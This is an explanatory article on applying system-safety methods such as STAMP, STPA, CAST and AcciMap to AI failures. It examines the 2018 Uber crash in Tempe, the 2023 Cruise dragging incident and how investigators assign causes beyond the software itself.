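# What system-safety and accident analyses have revealed about failures of deployed AI

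## How an AI failure can be analyzed without ascribing intentions to the AI

System safety is the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system of people, organizations and technology, not of its individual parts. Engineers developed it for aircraft, missiles and chemical plants, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). It is attractive partly because analysts can use it to explain a failure without first determining what happens inside the AI.

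An intention-free analysis of an AI failure describes what the AI component did and how it was connected to people and machines, without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to score claims for likely fraud, and an honest family loses its payments. An intention-free analysis would say that the model gave the claim a high score, a caseworker suspended the payments because of the score, and no later check reversed the decision. It would not say that the model wanted to catch cheats and did not care whom it hurt. Readers can accept this analysis whether or not they think AI systems have minds. It also shows more than one point at which somebody could have stopped the harm.

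### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "system accident" for an accident that arises from interactions among components rather than from the failure of any one of them. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued that organizations under pressure to cut costs drift toward the edge of safe operation through years of normal work, until an ordinary variation in someone's work sets off an accident. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson built on both ideas in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control of hazards.

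Leveson illustrates the need for this kind of analysis with a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer did this when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only started to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, and more reliable components would have behaved the same way. The system lacked a rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve.

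The claim that accidents can happen when no component has failed depends on defining failure narrowly, as a departure from specification. One could also say that the specification itself failed. The difference is partly verbal, but it affects whether engineers work on improving the parts or the requirements. The distinction is even less clear for a trained model, because nobody writes a line-by-line specification for it and a wrong prediction may fall within the error rate that its developers reported. There may be no clear answer to whether the model failed on that occasion, but there usually is one to why the error reached a person and stayed uncorrected.

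### Losses, constraints and controllers

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives fairly exact definitions of the basic terms used in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the STAMP method for finding hazards before an accident. A loss occurs when stakeholders lose something they value, such as life, property, sensitive information or reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A safety constraint states what must hold for the system to avoid the hazard.

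In the benefits office, the loss is income a family is entitled to, and the hazard is that the office withholds payment on a valid claim. The first constraint is that the office must not do this. The second is that, if it does, it must detect the error and restore the money before the family falls into debt. The list of hazards leaves out "the model gives a wrong score" because that names a component. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components at this stage, since an analyst who starts from a broken part tends to overlook less obvious causes.

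Controllers enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, an organization or a machine, and it acts on some process below it. Leveson takes four requirements for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to determine what state the process is in, and have a model of how the process works. Information about the state of the process is called feedback. A control structure is the map of all these loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up.

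Such a map might include a fraud model, a caseworker and, above them, a manager. The model scores each claim, and the caseworker sees the score and pays or suspends the claim. The manager sets the daily caseload and the rules for overriding a score, and she receives a monthly count of suspensions. If appeals go to a different department that reports to neither the caseworker nor the manager, the caseworker never learns that some of the suspended claims were valid, so he keeps assuming that a high score means fraud. The manager sees suspensions rise, concludes that the office is catching more fraud and raises the caseload, which leaves less time to read each file. The model still scores claims exactly as it did when it passed its tests. Testing it would reveal its error rate but not where the appeals went.

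Software that informs a human controller controls the process indirectly, and its errors can lead to accidents. Leveson therefore rejected the defence that a decision aid only advises and a human decides, which the office might offer for its model and caseworker. Feedback must also report what actually happened. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved, when the wiring registered only that power had reached the valve.

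In this account, we need to ascribe goals and beliefs to the caseworker and the manager, but not to the model. Leveson held that understanding the human part in accidents requires looking at "the goals and motives behind human behavior". A caseworker who accepts a high score without question may be careless, or he may have forty files to close by evening, and these two causes have different remedies.

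Practitioners do not always apply the same rule to machines. Leveson and Thomas define a process model as a representation of the controller's "internal beliefs", and they write of the Mars Polar Lander's loss that "the software thought the spacecraft had landed". A slide in Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction*, likewise describes the lander's computer as believing it is on the ground. These mental terms are shorthand. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that for software the process model may be only the variables an algorithm uses to choose its next action. The accident can be described just as fully without mental terms. The landing legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

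Describing a failure in terms of mechanism instead of intentions is harder for a large neural network, since engineers cannot simply look up a variable labelled "landed". Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, count this opacity among the reasons STPA needs adapting for AI. An account without intentions can still record the network's inputs, its outputs and who acted on the outputs, but it may not explain how the network produced them.

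### The model as the object of study

Much AI safety research is model-centric, meaning that it studies the AI model itself, including its training objective, its behavior under test and its internal workings. The training objective is the mathematical function that training increases or decreases. A long-standing concern is that developers may misspecify this objective by leaving out something they care about, so that training produces a model that scores well but still does harm. Researchers can study this problem without taking a view on whether machines have minds, because an objective is a formula. Model-centric analysis can therefore avoid ascribing intentions to the AI, as system-safety analysis can, but it studies the model rather than the larger system that includes it.

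Some people who draw the boundary narrowly still accept that what lies outside it matters. The chapter on technical approaches in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) excludes political, legal and social measures, but calls them "equally important" and adds that nobody implements a technical solution in isolation.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe argues that it is misleading to limit the analysis to the model. He writes that work under the name of AI safety has concentrated on the objective function, the data, the parameters and the task, and cites the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. He uses predictive policing to show what this focus misses. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a fairness metric, but police officers use the predictions at their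 own discretion and still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police. Those arrests become data for the next round of training, which brings the bias back, and no correction inside the model would have prevented this. A simulation of the retraining loop would expose the same drift, but only if it included the police.

Dobbe's other main argument is that training makes bad outputs rarer but cannot rule them out. One should therefore expect the model to go wrong sometimes and examine the safeguards around it: what catches the error, who can override it, and whether anyone hears about it.

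Dobbe applies the four requirements for control to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. In his reading, the system could affect the process because it informed decisions, but it fell short on the other three requirements: its inputs were illegitimate, it did not represent what a wrong accusation does to a family, and it had no safeguards. Dobbe was writing while the scandal was still under investigation and covers the four requirements in a single sentence, so the passage illustrates how they could organize an inquiry rather than carrying one out. He also calls it naive to suppose that the strategies of system safety can be "straightforwardly applied" to AI.

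Dobbe made the case more forcefully in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), arguing that the field has mistaken safety for the reliability of models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that high scores can hide the problem. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model ranks true cases above false ones. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues draw on the *Challenger* explosion, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that AI developers face the same organizational drift, and that a company can comply fully with its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe.

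These arguments make organizational causes plausible, but neither they nor an analogy with *Challenger* establishes how often actual AI failures have such causes. The evidence comparing these methods with older ones is also limited. According to the 2018 handbook, STPA had found everything that older methods found, and more, in every comparison. But according to Leveson's 2026 paper, very few scientific comparisons exist between STPA and HAZOP, the standard hazard study of the process industry, and many published ones have methodological weaknesses.

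### Three questions for each cause

Whether system-wide analysis earns its keep is therefore something to check case by case, and for any cause that an investigator reports one can ask:

1. Could testing the model have exposed it?
2. Could examining the training objective have exposed it?
3. Or did it take study of the organization and workflow?

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had "noticed" the white trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board, as Dobbe recounts, found that the automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing the Tesla's path". A closed-track test with a crossing truck could have exposed this limitation. The Board also found that the car's design let drivers disengage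 from driving for long stretches and use the automation in ways the manufacturer had warned against. Finding this second problem required looking at how people drove the car and what the manufacturer had done about it, because no test of the vision software would have revealed it.

The second question would reveal a different kind of fault. If the developers had trained the benefits model to predict which claims officials had investigated in the past, when the office wanted to know which claims were fraudulent, anyone who read the definition of the training target could have seen the mismatch.

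The causes an investigation finds depend in part on where the investigator stops. Leveson gives the example of an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot cleared for the Rozo approach typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. She lists seven explanations that each fit the record, including a crew that skipped a cross-check, a chart whose code for the beacon did not match the computer's, an airline that had not trained its pilots on duplicate codes, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. The finding could range from pilot error, if the investigator stops at the first explanation, to a gap in international regulation, if the investigator continues to the last. A count of "organizational causes" across many accidents therefore depends on where each investigator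 stopped.

### What the evidence can bear

Published analyses of AI failures rest on different kinds of records. Government crash investigators can trace one event from the vehicle up to the company's management. A hospital cohort study can measure the rates of missed cases and false alarms across thousands of patients, but it provides little information about why the hospital bought the software. Trials and fieldwork are needed to learn what staff did with the alerts. An algorithm audit with access to both scores and outcomes can trace an error to the choice of training target. Case records on chatbots show who was held responsible for a bad reply. Reviews of many incidents find patterns but are limited by gaps in the reports they pool. When a company writes up an incident with its own AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools), it works from logs that outsiders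 may never see, and it decides what to publish.

All of these analyses look backward, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge past decisions by an outcome that the people deciding could not know. Dobbe, following the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, says this bias usually appears in accident reports as a focus on what the operator did wrong instead of what made sense at the time. The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands shows how different the two accounts can be. During a restart, the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. Leveson's reconstruction shows that they had no training in starting up the plant, that they expected alarms during a restart, and that their displays did not give the rate at which the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the chemical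 they were heating could not react with the catalyst, which had been true of an earlier version of the catalyst. Leveson can only guess at the reasons for some of management's decisions, because the original investigators had not asked about them.

Hindsight bias also affects statistical work, because a researcher reading hospital files knows which patients turned out to have the disease, and the nurse looking at the alert did not. It affects the three questions too, since a test with a crossing truck is an obvious one to propose after a truck has crossed. Reconstructing what each person could see at the time, as Leveson does for Moerdijk, corrects for some of this bias, but not for how cases are selected. The disasters that Barkett and colleagues draw on are famous because they ended badly, and investigators seldom study organizations that drifted in the same way without an accident.

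## Official crash investigations: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Williston crash, is an independent US agency that determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes, but cannot regulate anyone. On 18 March 2018, a car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle that the ride-hailing company Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software. It was a test vehicle, not part of a commercial service. Uber had given free rides in earlier tests but stopped in November 2017. An employee sat in the driver's seat to monitor the software and take over in an emergency.

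### Six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) bases its timeline on data that the car logged and Uber gave to investigators. The software assigned each object around the car to a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and then predicted its path. It based the prediction on a goal associated with the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane, and on the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history and started again.

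| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
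| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes from left to right, which the software could have detected from a few consecutive positions. But each time it changed its classification of her, it had only one position to work from and could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification held for a moment, it predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It did not predict that she would move into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

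The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the victim's movement to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB is not quite consistent about the reason for this misclassification. In one passage, it blames the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it writes that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing, and it treats the misclassification as an ordinary difficulty of the technology. The second explanation fits better with the NTSB's description of the design.

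At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, there was no room left to do so, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, meaning a hazard that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases, called "action suppression", to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause also gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began.

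When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still could not prevent a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator had looked up about a second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had earlier slowed from about 44 mph for a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg.

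The late prediction probably mattered more than the one-second pause. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. By rough arithmetic, braking at once under those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, that version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The result is plausible, although Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew which scenario the software had to pass.

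### Causes outside the software

The Volvo came with its own collision-avoidance system, which could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

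Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British testing organization Thatcham Research got a similar result when it drove a standard car of the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking would take priority, which shows that the two systems could have run together.

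With the Volvo system off, a hard emergency stop depended on the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other took notes on the software from the passenger seat, using a laptop. Uber merged the two jobs after it installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it told investigators that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that merging the jobs removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties, and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. The evidence is weaker here than for the Volvo brakes, because nobody measured how often a second person working on a laptop notices hazards that the driver misses.

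Each car also had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so because someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers therefore knew that operators used phones at the wheel, and they could have used the recordings to find out how common it was.

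Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. On her final trip, she looked down toward the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. In Leveson's terms, the cameras collected feedback that did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

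Uber's group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in that field. The NTSB found the group deficient in all four parts of a safety management system: setting policy, assessing risks, checking that the controls work, and training staff and communicating with them about safety. For example, Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but the operator took neither. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor in Herzberg's death, but the missing tests show that Uber did not enforce some of its own rules.

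Uber trained its operators to handle pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, a hazard that its engineers had not built into the software's goals. The training took place on a closed course, with motorized dummies standing in for pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way on the road, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The NTSB does not explain how this gap between training and software persisted, but a safety management system is meant in part to find and close such gaps.

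Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person in the car, and Uber had filed no application or statement with the state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) quotes an NTSB investigator who complained that some of the self-assessments "read like marketing brochures".

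It is hard to know whether stricter state rules would have saved Herzberg. Uber already had a written ban on phone use and a training program, so it might have satisfied a rule that required companies only to submit plans. A more specific rule could have made a difference. After the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance that companies seeking a permit to test above 25 mph must use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training.

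### The operator as probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automation because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included the decision of the pedestrian, Herzberg, to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB included the software's failure to predict Herzberg's path in its findings, as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had not managed, but did not list it as a contributing factor.

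Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works. It tends to get worse as the system improves, because people who seldom see a failure become less likely to notice one. The NTSB cites evidence of this from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times under automated control. In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also applied the term to Uber's managers, because they had removed the second person from the test cars when testing seemed to be going well.

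The Board named the operator as the probable cause even though it had described her distraction as a typical effect of her working conditions. The human-factors consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this astonishing and suggests that safety agencies use "probable cause" for the last event that could have changed the outcome and "contributing factor" for anything earlier. If he is right, the label records the operator's place in the sequence and does not mean that her conduct mattered more than Uber's. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but a reader who sees only the one-sentence finding could easily miss the distinction between cause and blame.

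Green also doubts that every attentive driver would have avoided the crash. The NTSB calculated that a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding. That estimate seems reasonable, though one of the tests behind the Board's view of visibility was generous. A police officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but the officer presumably knew that somebody would be standing there. Green is less reliable on the software. He writes that it identified the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the car's log, it classed her as a bicycle at that point.

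*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains more broadly why blame settles on operators. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Press coverage of both focused more on the operators and pilots than on the design of their instruments and controls. Soon after the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator.

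Elish wrote before the NTSB published its final report, which supports her argument only in part. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas the Tempe operator failed to use the control she had. She had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and she was not allowed to use her phone. But she had no say in the limits on emergency braking, the deactivation of Volvo's automatic braking or the decision to have her work alone, and the NTSB found that each of these had made testing more dangerous or removed a safeguard. It was correct to name her as a cause, but an account that stops there makes the misattribution Elish describes.

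Only the operator faced criminal charges over the 2018 Uber crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### What testing the model could have exposed

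All the causes the NTSB reported can be identified without examining the training objective, which was the subject of the previous section's second question. The software faults were in the design rules for goals, tracking history and braking, and the other causes were outside the software. The table covers the other two questions.

| Cause | Could testing the model have exposed it? | Did it take study of the organization? |
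|---|---|---|
| No crossing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks | Yes, with a staged crossing | Only to explain why it persisted |
| Loss of tracking history when the class changed | Yes, if the class changed during the test | No |
| One-second pause and no braking to soften an impact | Yes, but Uber had chosen both | To learn whether operators could fill the gap |
| Volvo braking switched off | Only by testing the whole car | To learn why, and what replaced it |
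| Operator distracted by her phone | No | Yes |
| Second operator removed | No | Yes |
| Recordings rarely reviewed | No | Yes |
| No safety management system | No | Yes |
| Weak state oversight | No | Yes, including study of the regulator |

The software did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber could have tested for this failure with dummies it already owned. Pedestrians crossing a city street are a much more obvious hazard than most of the rare cases that developers worry about, although the test is easy to propose in hindsight.

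The questions apply less well to the pause and the inactive Volvo brakes, because Uber had introduced both on purpose and did not need a test to discover them. But Uber had not assessed how its decisions combined. The engineers who limited emergency braking relied on an attentive operator, while other decisions left that operator alone in the car, with a tablet to attend to and supervisors who seldom checked on her. Each decision had a defensible reason, but the combination was dangerous. System-safety methods are meant to find this kind of cause, which no test of the driving software alone would have found.

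The NTSB's final report documents how the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, but it does not examine how Uber had trained or tuned the component that classified her. A poor choice of training data or objective might have contributed to the crash, but readers cannot tell from the report. A model-centric analysis might have filled this gap. Researchers have since re-analyzed the crash with several formal accident methods, which the next section compares.

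### Cruise in San Francisco

The second case involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had won permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

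Cruise said in a recall notice that its collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it tried to pull over. Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm Cruise hired to examine the crash, found that one of the car's side cameras had captured the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

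When Cruise staff met state and federal regulators the next day, many employees, including senior leaders, already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings relied on a video to show it and did not describe it aloud, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the full recording. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to the press and its first written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

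Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers had wide access to the company, interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal messages, but the company was also their client. In January 2024 they blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials. Cruise went further in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreeing to pay a $500,000 fine.

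Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, drew on the law firm's and Exponent's findings in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He noted that neither investigation was meant to make safety recommendations, and he tried to supply the missing lessons. He argued that a driverless car needs to respond to a crash unfolding beside it and, after a collision, to locate the people involved before it moves. He also criticized the industry's reliance on a "minimal risk condition", a state the car should reach when something goes wrong, such as being parked at the roadside. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but it is not safer when a person is under the car.

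Simulations or track tests could have exposed the wrong classification and the decision to move, if someone had thought to test a collision that left a person under the car. No test of the driving software would have revealed how Cruise would treat its regulators. The company's lack of candor came after the woman's injuries and did not cause them, but it kept regulators from learning promptly what the cars could do to a person while the rest of the fleet was still on the road. Grouping it with Uber's neglected recordings as an organizational failure would mix a failure in the response to a crash with a cause of one.

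### What legal powers can and cannot achieve

Investigators with legal authority can check what people say against records that outsiders seldom get. The Tempe operator told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and police obtained streaming companies' records that showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. Investigators also visited the scene at the same hour as the crash and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to have seen her earlier than the video from the car's forward camera suggests. In that video, she emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact.

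Despite their authority, the investigators were not independent of the companies. Uber supplied the driving data, and both Uber and Volvo were formal parties to the investigation and ran their own simulations. The Board could check Volvo's simulations against the separate track tests at Thatcham, but it could do little to verify Uber's simulation of its revised software.

The NTSB issued six recommendations but could not make anyone follow them. In two, it asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building its safety management system. The Department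 of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must answer such recommendations in writing but need not adopt them, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. Many refusals concern cost, because federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules and the NTSB need not.

After the Williston crash, the Board had already asked NHTSA to verify that manufacturers restricted driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA declined, saying that it had no current plans to develop a method for this and would act if it found a pattern of defects. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) called that approach misguided because it meant waiting for harm to occur.

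The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the Board closed its recommendation to Uber on 26 April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving group. There was no public test of whether Uber had carried out the recommendation. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements when the crash report came out in November 2019.

The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) repeated the Board's request for mandatory safety information about developmental systems. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and Cruise filed its incomplete report under this order. The order gives regulators information after a crash, while the Board had asked for a review of each company's safeguards as a condition of testing. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national program to review automated vehicles,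 but participation would be voluntary.

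## One crash analyzed with CAST, AcciMap and FRAM

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) tried eight accident-analysis methods on the Tempe crash for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity. The UK government was funding the foundation to try investigating road crashes the way specialist agencies investigate air, rail and sea accidents, and the foundation needed to choose a method. Neville Stanton, a professor of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, worked from press coverage and the NTSB's short preliminary report because the final report was still eight months away.

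CAST, AcciMap and FRAM all treat an accident as the product of a whole system, but the analyst diagrams something different in each. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP, and its diagram shows who controlled what. Rasmussen's AcciMap links decisions and events across levels from equipment to government. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, traces how ordinary variation in linked activities can combine into an accident.

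### CAST: controllers and their reasons

A CAST analysis starts from the loss and the hazard that led to it. In Tempe, the loss was Elaine Herzberg's death, and the hazard was that a test car was on course to hit someone and nothing was about to stop it. The analyst then draws the control structure that should have prevented the hazard. At the bottom is the moving car, which both the driving software and the operator could steer and brake. At Uber, engineers set the software's limits, supervisors oversaw the operator, and managers directed both groups. Arizona and NHTSA had some authority over Uber.

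Next, the analyst takes the controllers one at a time and sets out what each was responsible for, what it did and what information it had. For the people in the structure, the analyst also tries to establish why their actions seemed reasonable to them at the time. CAST includes a category for flaws in a person's mental model, meaning their picture of what the system is doing. The NTSB's final report contains enough detail to show how this step works:

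- The operator was responsible for watching the road, but many trips on the same route may have persuaded her that the car could manage without her.
- The engineers limited emergency braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and they expected the operator to handle real emergencies.
- The managers put one person in each car so that they could run more of them, and they learned little about how that person behaved because supervisors seldom watched the recordings from inside the cars.

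These reasons do not excuse anyone, but they affect the choice of remedy. Uber already had a rule against using phones, so repeating it would have achieved little. Regular checks of the recordings would have shown managers how operators behaved, and operators who knew about the checks would probably have behaved differently.

The analyst then looks for problems that involve several controllers at once. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) classifies the causes of accidents by where they arise, and one category is coordination and communication among controllers. The engineers relied on the operator, but the managers decided to leave her alone in the car, and that conflict belongs in this category.

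Leveson has since distinguished between what happened in an accident, who or what brought it about, and why those conditions existed. Software that discards an object's tracking history belongs to the second category, while complacency, poor feedback and production pressure belong to the third. She argues that correcting the underlying reasons brings the widest benefit, because the details of a crash are usually unique, while poor feedback contributes to accidents throughout an industry.

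Stanton's own CAST analysis found failures at every level. Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its safety system, no international standards existed for vehicle automation, and neither the state nor the federal government regulated how companies tested it. Local planners had built a paved path across the median that looked like a pedestrian crossing. Uber's training had not prevented operators from using phones, and the car did not warn the operator about the pedestrian. Stanton concluded that the failures mainly concerned control rather than feedback. His diagram lists what went wrong at each level but gives few reasons why people acted as they did, though finding those reasons is much of CAST's purpose.

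### AcciMap: decisions on levels

Rasmussen also demonstrated AcciMap on a road accident, in which an oil truck crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir. His diagram has six levels, with government at the top and equipment and surroundings at the bottom.

Stanton used eight levels for the Tempe crash and started with an "Actor Map", which assigns a level to every person, organization and object that might have influenced the accident. The analyst then replaces each actor with the decisions, actions or failures that mattered and draws an arrow from each one to whatever it influenced.

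One line of arrows in Stanton's AcciMap shows why the car was in Arizona. California's regulators required a permit for testing, but Uber argued that it did not need one because a person sat in the driver's seat. The regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's cars, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test in his state instead. Another line concerns the place where Herzberg crossed the street. The paved path there lay on the direct route to a homeless shelter, and the sign telling people not to cross was small and unlit. At the top of the map, Stanton placed the lack of international technical standards, which left Uber without guidance on how to design or test its system.

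Stanton used the map to make recommendations for every level. He suggested new standards at the top, test permits from governments, and fences on medians that people might mistake for crossings. He recommended that Uber put two people in each car, give both of them controls and have them swap tasks regularly. At the bottom level, he suggested that drivers put their phones in the glovebox before setting off.

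However, the evidence is stronger for some arrows than for others. If Arizona had turned Uber away, the car would not have been in Tempe that night. It is much less clear that an international standard would have saved Herzberg, because nobody knows what it would have required or whether Uber would have followed it. An AcciMap shows both influences with the same kind of arrow. The levels also encourage the analyst to find something to put on each of them, so AcciMaps can be expected to include organizational and governmental causes, and each of those causes still needs its own evidence.

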